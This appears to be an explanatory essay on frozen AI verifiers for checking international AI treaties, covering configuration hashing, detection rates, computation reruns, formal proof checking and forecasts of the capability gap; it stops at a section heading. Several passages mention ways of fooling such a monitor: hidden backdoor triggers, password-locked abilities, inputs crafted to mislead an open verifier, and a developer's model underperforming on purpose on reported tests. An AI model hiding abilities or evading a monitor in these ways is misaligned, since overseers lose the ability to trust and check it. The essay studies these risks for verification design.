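# The capability gap between a frozen AI verifier and the frontier systems it monitors

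## What a frozen AI verifier is and why anyone would freeze it

A frozen AI verifier is an AI system that checks whether the parties to an agreement are keeping it, and whose configuration they have fixed so that each can confirm that nothing has changed. The idea is part of research on international limits on AI, under which rival states would need to check each other's data centres without learning each other's secrets. A shared AI system could read the sensitive material for both states. Freezing the verifier protects it from tampering, but the AI systems it monitors keep improving, so a verifier that was good enough when the parties accepted it gradually misses more. To replace it, the parties must examine a new one and come to trust it, and there is no settled answer on how often they should do so.

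No state or company operates such a verifier, and diplomacy is still some way from requiring one. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round due in November, and to set up a channel for AI-related incidents, according to *Urgent* (2026), a bulletin from China's state news agency, Xinhua. ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026) also reported the incident channel, along with plans to speed up work on military crisis communications. Neither the dialogue nor the incident channel involves inspecting data centres. The field is still preparing for verification, and the Institute for Progress report *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D* recommends that Washington use the dialogue to "prepare verification measures".

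### An example: two states and one shared reader

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes that a coalition led by two rivals, the United States and China, limit how much computing power anyone on its members' territory may use to train a single AI model. The coalition would set the limit in FLOP (the number of arithmetic operations that a training run uses) and track AI chips to verify compliance.

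Tracking a state's chips shows how much computing power it has, but someone has to read the records to learn what the chips were doing. Those records are among the most sensitive things a company or an army owns. The example arrangement handles these records as follows.

1. Each large data centre keeps a case file on every big computing job. The file holds the training logs, the code, and transcripts of what any AI agents wrote and did during the work.
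2. The operator encrypts the file and sends it to a sealed facility in a third country. Both states have inspected the facility's hardware, and both guard it.
3. Inside, one AI model that both states have accepted reads the file, with a few software tools to help, and gives it a suspicion score from 0 to 100.
4. A score of 70 or more produces the verdict "refer", and a lower score produces "consistent with the treaty". The facility signs the verdict, sends it to both states and erases the file.
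5. Human inspectors take up every case marked "refer".

Most of these parts come from Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a study of how states could check compliance with AI agreements. They describe a neutral data centre that both sides verify and monitor, code that both sides review before it runs, and human assessors who can send out only a yes or a no per judgment. They don't specify what kind of program does the automated reading, but they mention options from simple classifiers to large multimodal models. Their ideal is computing that stays secret from outsiders while its owner can still prove exactly what it did. They say no known system achieves this yet, but they think existing hardware could come close, and that a few years of serious effort could make rules for data centres verifiable.

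The verdict does not determine any punishment. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) separates verification from enforcement and points to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks compliance with nuclear agreements and refers apparent violations to states, mainly through the UN Security Council. That paper and Harack and colleagues both use "Verifier" for the party that checks compliance and "Prover" for the party that must show it. In the example, the AI system is the verifier, and each state is both an inspector and inspected.

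Human inspectors could read the files, and probably should in a handful of disputed cases, but a facility can't wipe their memories afterward as it can a computer's. Harack and colleagues consider having assessors live and work in isolation for years after seeing secret material, but judge this unworkable in most situations. The largest objects also run from gigabytes to petabytes, and at that size a person may see little that the tools have missed. Zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method of proving a fact without revealing the data behind it, would avoid the secrecy problem altogether. But they require enormous amounts of computing, and it is unclear whether they can answer most of the questions an AI treaty would raise.

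### What the parties freeze, and how they know that it stayed frozen

Freezing a verifier means holding constant more than the model's weights, the billions of numbers it learned in training. The same weights can give different verdicts under different instructions or with less computation.

| Frozen part | In the example | What a quiet change could do |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The one language model that both states accepted | Alter any judgment and leave the rest of the configuration looking normal |
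| Instructions | The text that sets out the treaty's rules and tells the model what to look for | Narrow the definition of a violation |
| Tools | A program that searches the file and one that estimates training compute | Hand the model a wrong figure |
| Thresholds | A score of 70 triggers "refer" | Let more violations through, if someone raises it to 90 |
| Computing budget | The amount of reasoning the model may write for each file | Cut the reading short on long or difficult files |

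The budget matters because current models reach better answers when they can use more computing power on a question. The time a model takes can also hint at what it found, and a fixed length of output prevents this. The parties would also want to fix the sampling settings, which control how much chance enters the model's choice of words. With chance removed, the same file should produce the same verdict each time, which helps when a state contests a verdict.

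All of these parts are files, or settings stored in files, so the parties can compute a cryptographic hash of the whole package, which turns data of any size into a short string of fixed length. *If you can't trust then verify*, an essay on AI treaties, explains that changing one bit of the file changes the string completely. The string reveals nothing about the file's contents, and no one knows a practical way to construct a different file with the same string under a modern hash such as SHA-256. On the day they accept the verifier, each state computes the hash on its own machine. The two compare results and write the string into an annex to the treaty. From then on, either state can ask the facility for the hash of the configuration in use and compare it with the one in the annex.

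A dishonest host could report the approved file's hash while running a different model. To prevent this, the chip that runs the model must compute the hash itself, inside a protected area. It then uses a key that never leaves the hardware to sign the hash and a random number that the inspecting state has just chosen. The random number prevents the host from reusing an old report. The guarantee depends on the hardware being secure. Harack and colleagues warn that a great power with unrestricted physical access to a machine can undermine any control built into it, so both states guard the building.

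### Why not let it improve?

A matching hash proves that the model is the same one the two states accepted. This matters because, before accepting it, each state had its own experts test this exact set of weights, search it for hidden behaviour and argue over its instructions. None of that work carries over automatically to a different set of weights. Harack and colleagues describe models whose makers lock certain abilities behind a password, and they think it possible that no known test would reveal the lock. A state that receives an "improved" verifier from its rival has to worry about a similar trick, a hidden trigger that makes the model approve a bad file. Harack and colleagues also advise treating any system as vulnerable until it has survived years or decades of extreme scrutiny, and a verifier can only accumulate that much scrutiny if its weights stay the same.

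A verifier's performance record also applies only to the version that was tested. If the verifier caught 400 of 500 test violations, that result applies to those weights with those instructions and that threshold. A successor may well do better, but it has no record until the states pay for a new examination.

Another reason to freeze the verifier is to protect each state's secrets. A model that kept learning from the files it read would retain one state's secrets even after the files were erased, and might reveal them while evaluating the other state's files.

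These are good arguments against casual change, but weaker arguments for never changing anything. Harack and colleagues themselves note that verification schemes tend to start out imperfect and improve through revision, as important parts of nuclear arms control did. The parties under inspection also adapt. After the United States restricted chip sales to China, Nvidia designed several new chips for the Chinese market. If a treaty froze its verifier for good, only the inspected side could adapt.

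### What researchers have proposed and built

The case for using an AI model as a neutral party comes from *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues at Google and Google DeepMind, 2025). The paper starts from an old problem in cryptography, in which two parties who distrust each other want a joint answer without showing each other their data. Cryptography works well when the question is a precise calculation, but poorly for a question such as "does this code treat customers' passwords carelessly?". The paper proposes that the parties agree on a model, a prompt, and limits on inputs and outputs, then run the model in an environment that keeps no memory between cases and has a fixed path for information. In one example, which is close to the treaty case, a regulator and a company agree on a model and a prompt, and the model reads the company's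 code and can answer only YES or NO.

This was a proposal, and Shumailov and colleagues acknowledge that its guarantees are heuristic, whereas those of cryptography are mathematical. Their one small experiment used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a model now long out of date, which recognised only 14% of correct solutions to a colouring puzzle. It did better when it wrote a program to do the checking, which is a good reason to give a verifier tools. They also give two warnings that apply directly to freezing. In practice, the parties can fully inspect a sealed environment only if the model's weights are open to them. That openness helps a state trust the verifier, but it also lets a state that wants to cheat study the model at leisure and prepare inputs that mislead it.

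In September 2026, *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, 2026) presented a working prototype that ran three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters inside protected hardware from Intel and Nvidia. The system hashes the weights once, at start-up, which took about a minute. It then issues signed evidence tying each output to a particular model, prompt and input. In the document-question test, measuring and signing with hardware evidence added at most 0.13% to the running time. A purely cryptographic method cited in the paper needs about five minutes to produce one token (a word or piece of a word) from a model of similar size. A second model checks every answer for leaked secrets within a fixed reasoning budget. If its verdict is unreadable, the system treats the answer as flagged, which is a sensible default for a treaty verifier too.

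So freezing a model looks feasible with little overhead, at least for small models. The prototype is much weaker evidence about how well a frozen model would judge. Duddu and He tested it on answering questions about documents, finding categories that several private collections share, and searching a private database. Their hostile queries tried to extract secrets, whereas a state might try to get a clean verdict for a bad file. They also trust the chip makers and address only some side channels, which are leaks through things like timing or power use.

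Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* describes a more ambitious auditor. Two organisations jointly hire an AI system and agree on its questions. It goes through all of one side's data, asks for anything that seems to be missing, and writes a report that both receive. The auditor's servers then delete the data. The report covers the answers, how good the auditor's access was, and whether anyone tried to distort its conclusions. That would be useful in a treaty, but every extra sentence in a report could reveal a secret. Forethought considers the idea technologically difficult because the valuable uses need very high reliability, and suggests starting with prototypes and with legal, financial and supply-chain audits.

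*If you can't trust then verify* presents an early draft scheme by Naci Cankaya in which rivals don't share a machine, because it considers chips that both sides trust probably unworkable. Each side brings its own computer into a sealed audit room, the machines connect only through simple optical links, and only a signed "within-treaty" message leaves. An inspecting state could presumably update its own auditor whenever it liked, since its rival would only need to check the outgoing message. But it would give up a verdict that both sides had agreed in advance to respect. The case for a shared, frozen verifier is strongest where disputes over the verdict would be more damaging than using a somewhat outdated verifier.

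### Measuring what the verifier catches

Suppose the facility reads 1,000 case files a month, and 20 of them contain a real violation. (All figures in this example are invented.) The verifier flags 16 of the 20. Its detection rate, the share of real violations that it flags, is 80%, and its miss rate is 20%. It also flags 49 of the 980 compliant files, a false alarm rate of 5%. The inspectors receive 65 referrals, about a quarter of them genuine.

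Lowering the threshold can catch more violations but also raise more false alarms. Moving it from 70 to 50, for example, might catch 18 violations instead of 16 but increase false alarms from 49 to 147, so a detection rate means very little without the false alarm rate.

The capability gap is the difference in ability between the verifier and the strongest system it must monitor. One way to measure it is with Elo ratings, which come from chess and use the difference between two players' ratings to calculate the expected win rate. Suppose the verifier rates 1,500 on a broad set of reasoning and programming tasks, and the strongest monitored system rates 1,600. The gap is 100 points, and the stronger system should win 64% of their contests. A year later, the best system rates 1,800, while the verifier, being frozen, still rates 1,500. The gap is now 300 points, and the expected win rate is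 85%.

The gap doesn't directly measure detection, since a weak verifier can still spot a clumsy violation. But suppose detection has fallen to 60% over that year. The verifier now catches 12 of 20 violations, and if false alarms hold steady, the inspectors see 61 referrals a month instead of 65. They would not notice the drop, or they might credit the treaty with improving behaviour. Only cases with known answers, such as planted violations, would expose the decline in detection.

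A clean record is also weaker evidence of compliance when the detection rate is lower. *If you can't trust then verify* gives a rule for cases where the parties can check only a random sample. After *n* checks that find no violation, they can be 95% sure that less than 3/*n* of the activity is in violation, so 300 clean checks give a limit of 1%. The rule assumes that the auditor recognises every violation it checks. If it recognises only a share *d* of them, and a share *p* of the activity is in violation, each check flags a violation with probability *pd*. The chance of finding none in *n* checks is then roughly e^(−*npd*), which falls to 5% when *npd* is about 3, so the limit becomes 3/(*nd*). At a detection rate of 60%, the limit after 300 clean checks rises to about 1.7%.

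A frozen verifier becomes less effective over time for three reasons. The systems it monitors grow more capable, so it has more trouble following their work and detecting anything concealed in it. They also leave less evidence that it can read, for instance when a model reasons in internal representations instead of written language. Finally, developers learn how the verifier behaves, so they can "teach to the test", a phrase Harack and colleagues use when warning against publishing test material.

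## Which compliance checks age and which do not

The decline in detection affects some of the verifier's work more than the rest. For each case file, the facility in the example adds up chip-hours, compares files, reads code and judges what some AI agents were trying to do. A growing capability gap makes the last job much less reliable and barely affects the first, so the parties should start a schedule by sorting the jobs by how much the gap affects them. One test is to imagine that the monitored system becomes far more capable overnight, while its chips, its training methods and the treaty's rules stay the same. If the verifier's answer would be just as reliable, the gap does not age that check.

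| Check | Does a wider capability gap weaken it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips | No | A chip is the same object whatever model runs on it |
| Rerunning a sample of logged computation and comparing results | No | The machine repeats arithmetic and compares numbers without having to understand them |
| Checking a formal proof | No | Every step either follows a fixed rule of logic or fails |
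| Classifying workloads by power use and network traffic | Indirectly | The check needs no insight into the model, but new training methods change the patterns |
| Reading training code | Partly | A simple program can check the code's structure, but working out its purpose takes skill |
| Judging a model's reasoning | Yes | The verifier must follow the reasoning and notice what is missing |
| Judging a developer's explanations | Yes | The verifier must tell a sound argument from a persuasive one, on a subject the developer knows better |

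Counting chips hardly needs AI. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), a study from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes inspectors who visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure that none leave. Fewer than 20 factories make these chips, so inspectors could also track them from production. However, the definition of an AI chip does age. The United States has already revised its export-control criteria, and Scher and Thiergart warn that pooled gaming hardware might one day matter too.

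Workload classification uses external signs to tell training from ordinary use. MIRI's *Summary* of the study explains that large training runs stand out because they need fast links between groups of chips. A classifier built on that pattern becomes outdated when engineers learn to train with less communication. Scher and Thiergart see more promise in a physical limit. For example, a group of 128 chips could have fast internal links but an external connection that carries enough data for text and too little for efficient training. Such a limit is harder to fool than a classifier, though the same engineering progress would gradually make it less effective.

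### Rerunning a computation

Suppose a company declares that it trained a model with certain code and data. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes checking the declaration by repeating small, random pieces of the training.

1. During training, the operator regularly saves checkpoints, which are snapshots of the model's weights. It gives the inspecting state a hash of each checkpoint and of the code and data, so it can't swap them later.
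2. After the run, the inspecting state picks a pair of neighbouring checkpoints at random.
3. The operator sends both into the sealed facility, with the code and data that it used between them.
4. The facility loads the earlier checkpoint and runs the declared code on the declared data.
5. It compares the resulting weights with the later checkpoint. If they agree within a set tolerance, that piece of the declaration passes.

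The facility can check training by repeating it, without knowing what the model can do. Training is a long series of additions and multiplications, and repeating them gives the same result however capable the finished model is. The facility can check a finished model's answers in the same way, by rerunning a random sample of prompts. In the sampling rule above, the share *d* of false records that the check recognises should therefore stay close to 1, so 300 clean reruns support the same 1% limit in the treaty's fifth year as in its first. Rerunning a larger model takes a larger machine, so the facility may have to buy hardware, but it doesn't need a more capable verifier.

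Step 5 allows a tolerance because different chips round numbers differently, and some chips vary slightly from run to run. In some training experiments, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, this variation was small compared with the signs of a false declaration. It seems easy to control when running finished models. Even so, a mismatch could come from cheating, a software error or a cosmic ray flipping a bit, as Cankaya notes in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, the draft behind the sealed audit room described earlier. He wants the parties to learn the typical false alarms through testing and to agree in advance on a procedure for determining the cause of a mismatch.

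A successful rerun shows that the declared work leads to the declared result, but the treaty may have forbidden that work. Cankaya considers the covert use of an approved model for a banned purpose to be the hardest violation, and there the rerun would match perfectly. A match also doesn't strictly prove that the operator did the work as declared, since someone might prepare a false record that reproduces well. Researchers have proposed extra constraints against this, such as verifiably random starting weights and data order. These defences are heuristic and have had few experimental tests so far, so this part of the check could age as attackers improve.

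Work that the operator never declared is outside the sample altogether. To rule it out, inspectors can compare the chip-hours available with those that the declared work explains:

chip-hours explained = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per chip-hour × utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that goes into useful work. It ranges from below 1% to around 90% depending on the job, so inspectors have to estimate it for efficient work of the declared kind. Suppose 10,000 chips run for 1,000 hours, or 10 million chip-hours, and each chip can perform at most 3.6 × 10^18 operations an hour. The operator declares a run of 1.3 × 10^25 operations. If the inspectors use a treaty figure of 40% utilisation, the run accounts for about 9 million chip-hours and leaves 1 million unexplained. If engineers have since reached 50%, the run took only 7.2 million, and the operator had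 2.8 million to spare. The arithmetic is still sound, but the inspectors underestimate the spare chip-hours because the treaty's utilisation figure is out of date.

### Proof checking

Mathematics offers the clearest example of a small fixed program that checks the work of far stronger systems. A formal proof spells out every step, down to the basic rules of logic, in a language a computer can read. Lean, the proof-checking software most popular with mathematicians, has a core called the kernel, which accepts a step only if one of its fixed rules allows it. Finding a proof can take extraordinary ingenuity, but the kernel checks it by mechanically applying the same rules, no matter who or what found it.

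The results of autumn 2026 show how wide the gap can be. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) recalls that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to stack spheres, took some 20 work-years and 500,000 lines. In September 2026, Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, 13 million lines long, that its AI had written in 11 days. Four days later, OpenAI announced a Lean-checked proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can blow up when an outside force acts on the fluid. In November, Lean confirmed a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with AI, as Naru News' *What is a formal proof?* reports. No human could have checked 13 million lines in any reasonable time. The difficulty for Lean was the proof's size. The mathematician who runs the blog Xena ran out of memory on his own machine, and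 compiled the Fermat proof only after Anthropic lent him one with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes.

Even a proof checker sometimes needs an update. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers. Lean accepted the proof because of a bug in its kernel. The developers pushed a fix an hour after receiving a report, according to *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. A treaty's frozen copy would have kept the bug until both states approved a new version. The bug was not caused by the kernel being less intelligent than the system that wrote the proof. But stronger AI will probably find more such bugs, so the inspected side's abilities matter a little even here.

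The usual remedy is to run several checkers written by different people. According to the release notes for Lean (2026), an independent checker called nanoda did not share the bug, though Kumar had found a different one in it. Lean's Kernel Arena runs the same tests on more than a dozen checkers, written in languages from C++ to Haskell. In *Lean4Lean*, Carneiro wrote a checker in Lean itself and then proved parts of it correct, which exposed another bug. Two states could freeze two or three such programs and accept a proof only if all of them accepted it.

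No checker can confirm that the formal statement matches what people meant. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean counts zero among the natural numbers and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean would reject any proof of this version. A statement that is accidentally too easy to prove is more dangerous, because its proof will pass. For example, the two states might require a proof that a logging program records every job using more than 1,000 chips. If the formal text defines a "job" as one that finishes normally, the proof may be flawless even though the log omits every job that crashed.

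Such mismatches are common. When OpenAI released 722 mathematical papers in October 2026, 290 theorems came with Lean code. In around 38 cases, the code did not state the paper's main theorem, according to the Xena blog, though OpenAI had not said that it did. The statement can also be hard to read. For the classification of finite simple groups, its meaning depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the blog's author had met nobody who claimed to have checked all the difficult definitions.

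Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen argue in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (2026) that OpenAI's Lean proof does not correspond to the proof in its written paper. They also show that resolving the ambiguities of mathematical prose is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. Their result covers every possible text, but a treaty would need only a few statements, which experts on both sides could debate before signing. The states could then use a Lean tool such as Comparator to check that a submitted proof establishes exactly the statement set in advance and uses only permitted assumptions.

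DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, object that mechanical checking separates solving a problem from understanding it. That is a serious objection in mathematics, where understanding is much of the point, but an inspector who wants to know whether a logging program can skip an entry may be content with a proof that is hard to follow. The greater limitation is that few of a treaty's questions have a precise formal statement. With considerable engineering work, formal methods can establish what a piece of software does, but nobody knows how to write "this model is safe" as a theorem.

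### A warhead detector with a 1970s processor

Arms control has a physical example of a frozen instrument, the information barrier. Inspectors can confirm that an object is a real warhead by measuring its gamma radiation, but the full measurement would reveal secrets of its design. The barrier takes the measurement and displays only a pass or a fail. The host has to trust that the device leaks nothing, and the inspector has to trust that the host has not rigged it. Kütt and Glaser (2019) report in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* that no design had satisfied both sides after some thirty years of research.

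Their answer was to use very old electronics. They built a prototype around an Apple IIe computer and its 6502 processor, a 1970s design with 4,237 transistors, compared with billions in a modern chip. A processor that small has little room for a hidden function, and enthusiasts have mapped it transistor by transistor. Its makers also had no reason to sabotage it, because nobody had yet imagined using it to inspect warheads.

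The device first measures a trusted reference object and sorts the gamma rays into 12 energy bands, which become the template. It then measures the object under inspection in the same way and calculates

χ² = Σ (*Mᵢ* − *Tᵢ*)² ÷ *Tᵢ*

where *Tᵢ* is the template's count in band *i*, *Mᵢ* is the new count, and the sum runs over all 12 bands. If the template has 400 counts in a band and the new object has 440, that band adds 1,600 ÷ 400 = 4 to the total. A high total means a fail. Kütt and Glaser used a cobalt-60 source as the reference and added a weak caesium-137 source to make the false object. They measured each 150 times, and the scores separated clearly. A measurement takes two to three minutes at the count rate they expect in a real inspection, and the spectra were essentially identical to those from a modern detector.

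The old processor is good enough because what it measures doesn't change. Caesium-137 emits gamma rays at 661.7 kiloelectronvolts, and no laboratory can change that. The experiment used small laboratory sources instead of warheads, and the parties would still have to negotiate the pass mark. But it shows that a frozen instrument can be decades out of date and work as well as ever, provided that its task is narrow and its target stays the same.

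A language model that reads case files has neither advantage. It might share one benefit of age, since a model that predates the treaty is less likely to hide a trigger designed to defeat the treaty. But it reads material written by an opponent who adapts, and it has billions of weights, so nobody can map them as people mapped the 6502 processor. Even reruns and hashes depend on secure hardware and cryptography. Scher and Thiergart warn that very capable AI might break both, and they think trying to design checks now that would withstand superintelligence is probably futile.

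### When the rule goes out of date

Even if every check works perfectly, the treaty can lose its effect, because a fixed limit on computing power allows more capable models every year. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that algorithms become about three times as efficient annually, so a model needing 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips in 2022 would have needed only about 1,000 in 2024. Hardware also improves, providing about 1.3 times as much computing power per dollar each year.

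If a treaty caps training runs at 10^24 operations, then after *t* years at the threefold annual rate, a run at the cap achieves what would have taken 3^*t* × 10^24 operations when the states signed. After three years that is 2.7 × 10^25 operations, or 27 times the limit. The verifier correctly marks the run "consistent with the treaty". Its detection rate, measured against the rule as written, hasn't fallen, so testing it with planted violations would not reveal the problem.

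To hold capability steady, the states would have to cut the cap by two thirds every year, to about 3.7 × 10^22 operations by the third year. Smaller runs need fewer chips, so inspectors would also have to monitor smaller sites. A cluster of 5,000 H100s draws about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes, and Scher and Thiergart think a state could hide one. Harack and colleagues account for this problem in their schemes by assuming that algorithms will improve rapidly and that developers will be able to spread training across many small data centres.

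The states could write a falling cap into the treaty from the start to avoid renegotiating it every year, but they would have to predict how fast efficiency will grow. If efficiency doubles annually, the cap should fall to 1/8 of its original value in three years, compared with 1/125 if efficiency grows fivefold annually. A formula can make updates rarer, though someone still has to compare it with what developers are achieving. In the example, the cap is part of the frozen instructions, so changing it counts as an update even if the model stays the same.

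*Verifying International Agreements on AI* concludes more broadly that preventing a given capability forever is probably not viable. It suggests using verification to watch the newest capabilities, so that states can prepare defences before those capabilities spread. A fixed cap suits that purpose somewhat better, since whoever uses the most computing power tends to stay ahead. But the states would have to say openly that the cap is only meant to give them time to prepare.

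### What to move from judgement to evidence

The checks that need judgement age fastest, so the parties should give the verifier as few of them as possible. How far they can do this varies greatly among the rules Cankaya lists for a possible agreement. One rule would make developers register a hash of every model and checkpoint. Checking this depends almost entirely on evidence, so an old verifier can do it as well as a new one. Another rule would allow only approved models to run. Reruns can confirm which model ran, but the safety tests behind the approval have to keep up with the models, and MIRI observes that AI capabilities are still outpacing evaluators' ability to test them.

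Checking a ban on certain uses, such as covert influence campaigns, takes more judgement. A rerun can show that a transcript is genuine, but someone still has to decide what the text was for. Cankaya's rule that models keep a readable chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes before it acts or answers) is even harder to check. The verifier would have to judge whether the reasoning reflects what the model is doing, and a stronger model may reason in ways that a weaker verifier can't follow.

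Training code falls somewhere in between, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* shows how the parties could divide the work. They could require operators to submit the code in standard parts that match the ordinary form of training:

*gᵢ* = ∇*L*(*f*(*Xᵢ*; *Wᵢ*)) and *Wᵢ₊₁* = *Wᵢ* + *u*(*g₁*, …, *gᵢ*)

*Wᵢ* stands for the weights at step *i*, and *f* is the model's calculation on a batch of data *Xᵢ*. *L* measures the error, and the gradient *gᵢ* gives the direction in which the error changes fastest. The function *u* uses the gradients up to step *i* to compute a small change in the weights. A simple program can confirm that the code has this structure, recompute the gradient by a second method and require *u* to be short, for instance under 10,000 characters. The AI verifier then has to read only *f*, *L* and the data. The structure could also become outdated, but probably more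 slowly than a model's skill at reading code.

A safety case, which is a developer's explanation of why its system is safe, is the hardest item on the list for a frozen verifier to check. It may argue that the system is too weak to cause a catastrophe, or that the safeguards around it would work. Inspectors can rerun the experiments it cites and confirm the numbers. But deciding whether those experiments support the conclusion takes judgement, and the verifier has to be nearly as capable as the system it is judging unless aids such as a debate between two models can make up the difference. Checks that need this kind of judgement should determine how often the verifier is updated, because the others could run for years on the same configuration.

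When a check has to rely on the verifier's judgement, the parties can at least keep the evidence. The example facility erases each case file after signing the verdict. Under Cankaya's design, the operator would keep the file, and the inspecting state would hold only a hash, with the right to demand the file later. A better verifier could then reread old files, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that this prospect might deter long-running violations even when everyone knows that today's checks are unreliable. However, the operator would have to guard its secrets for longer, and a violation discovered after three years may involve a model that has been in use for most of that time.

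## How fast the monitored systems pull ahead

The checks that rely on judgement weaken as the capability gap widens. To choose an update interval, the parties therefore need to know how large the gap is when the verifier enters service and how much it grows each year. Nobody publishes either number for treaty verification. But several organisations track how quickly the best public models improve, and because a frozen verifier doesn't improve, the gap grows at the rate they measure.

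### Measures of progress

The broadest measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research organisation Epoch AI calculates from models' scores on many benchmarks. A single benchmark stops being useful once the best models get nearly everything right, so the index links old and new benchmarks on one scale. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 on this scale, and OpenAI's GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150. The best score has risen in a roughly straight line by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Non-reasoning models improved by about 6 points a year.

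The latest record is well above Epoch's trend line. In October 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 shared the top score of 169, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in Epoch's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*. The 11 November issue lists a new record of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic had released two days earlier. The trend line, fitted to models released up to June, predicts 168 for that week, with a 90% chance that the next record falls between about 164 and 174. The new score is at the top of that range and came about five months before the line would have reached it. Some of the excess may come from rescoring, since Epoch first gave GPT-6 Astra 166 and later listed it at 169.

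A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete on its own. Testers collect tasks, find or estimate how long each would take a human expert, and calculate the task length at which the model succeeds with a chosen probability. For example, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeds 80% of the time on cybersecurity tasks that take an expert 16 minutes.

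In November 2025, AISI estimated that this horizon was doubling every 8 months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains that it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months by February 2026. Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, did much better than either estimate predicted, and AISI doesn't know whether they mark a new trend. AISI also calculates that horizons on software tasks have doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024, based on results from METR, a research non-profit.

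If the frontier system's horizon doubles every *T* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(*m*/*T*) over *m* months. If the verifier started with the same horizon, the frontier system can then handle tasks that many times longer than the verifier can.

| Doubling time | After 6 months | After 12 months | After 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months (AISI, cyber tasks, November 2025) | 1.7 times | 2.8 times | 8 times |
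| 4.7 months (AISI, cyber tasks, February 2026) | 2.4 times | 5.9 times | 34 times |
| 4.2 months (METR's software tasks) | 2.7 times | 7.2 times | 53 times |

Suppose the states had frozen a verifier that could manage one-hour tasks. Under the first estimate, they would expect the best systems to manage eight-hour tasks two years later. Under the estimate available three months after the first, they would expect 34-hour tasks instead. A small change in the doubling time affects the forecast much more over two years than over six months, which is one argument for short intervals.

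The newer estimate also has weaknesses. AISI timed human experts on only a little over a third of its tasks and relied on experts' guesses for the rest. Only six tasks take eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so the suite can barely measure the strongest models. AISI also limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, because without a limit the models succeed too often for AISI to calculate a time horizon. However, the estimate doesn't depend heavily on any single model, and stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months whichever one is left out.

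The index rises linearly while horizons grow exponentially. With a doubling time of 4.2 months, horizons double nearly three times a year, or about once for every 5 points the index gains. A steady rise in the index can therefore accompany very rapid growth in the work a system can do unsupervised.

### The gap after 6, 12 and 24 months

The index makes the forecast a matter of simple arithmetic:

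gap after *t* years = *F* + *r* × *t* − *V*

*F* is the best score on the day the verifier enters service, *r* is the yearly rise in the best score, and *V* is the verifier's own score. Suppose the states put a verifier into service on 9 November 2026, when *F* was 174, and expect *r* to be 14 points. The table compares using Claude Fable 5.2 itself as the verifier with using Kimi K3, a model scoring 157 that the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026.

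| Verifier | On the first day | After 6 months | After 12 months | After 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (174) | 0 | 7 | 14 | 28 |
| Kimi K3 (157) | 17 | 24 | 31 | 45 |

A 14-point gap is about the difference between OpenAI's o3 (April 2025) and its GPT-5.5 Pro (April 2026). The first row is the most favourable case, but it is unlikely because Anthropic would have to show the weights of its best model to both states.

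The second row shows the effect of the approval lag, the time between fixing a version's weights and putting it into service. When Moonshot released Kimi K3, the best public model was about 5 points ahead. If the two states had started examining Kimi K3 that day and finished in under four months, which would be quick for a treaty, their verifier would have entered service 17 points behind the best public model. Rescoring may have exaggerated that gap by a few points, because Kimi K3's score comes from a list Epoch compiled before the autumn models came out. The score also has ordinary measurement error, and Epoch's 90% range for it runs from 155 to 160.

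### The head start

Public scores cover only models that outsiders can test, so they miss whatever developers are using internally. In April 2026, AISI's testers and other selected users had access to Claude Mythos Preview. In June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public, describing it as a "Mythos-class" model that it had made safe for general use. The public therefore waited about two months for a model of that class, plus however long Anthropic had Mythos Preview before sharing it.

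A developer can also improve a model without giving it a new name. AISI later received a newer version of Mythos Preview, which was the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated attacks on company networks. It completed one in 6 of 10 attempts and the other, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10. A treaty that counted only new releases would have missed this improvement.

At 14 points a year, each month of private use adds about 1.2 points to the gap, so two months add a little over 2 points and six months add 7. This hidden part of the gap grows when a developer delays releasing a finished model to do more safety work. The states could require developers to test their internal models and report the scores to the facility, but they would also have to verify those scores, and a developer might benefit from having its model do badly on purpose.

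The verifier probably starts out behind the systems it monitors. Both states need to examine its weights, and a company is unlikely to give its best model to a foreign government. This suggests using an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag by finding the first day on which a public closed model had matched its score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, up from 64 days when its weights were released on 4 November. The lag grew because the model hadn't changed and no better open-weight model had replaced it in those 29 days. A frozen verifier falls further behind in the same way.

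Other measurements give longer lags, especially in cybersecurity:

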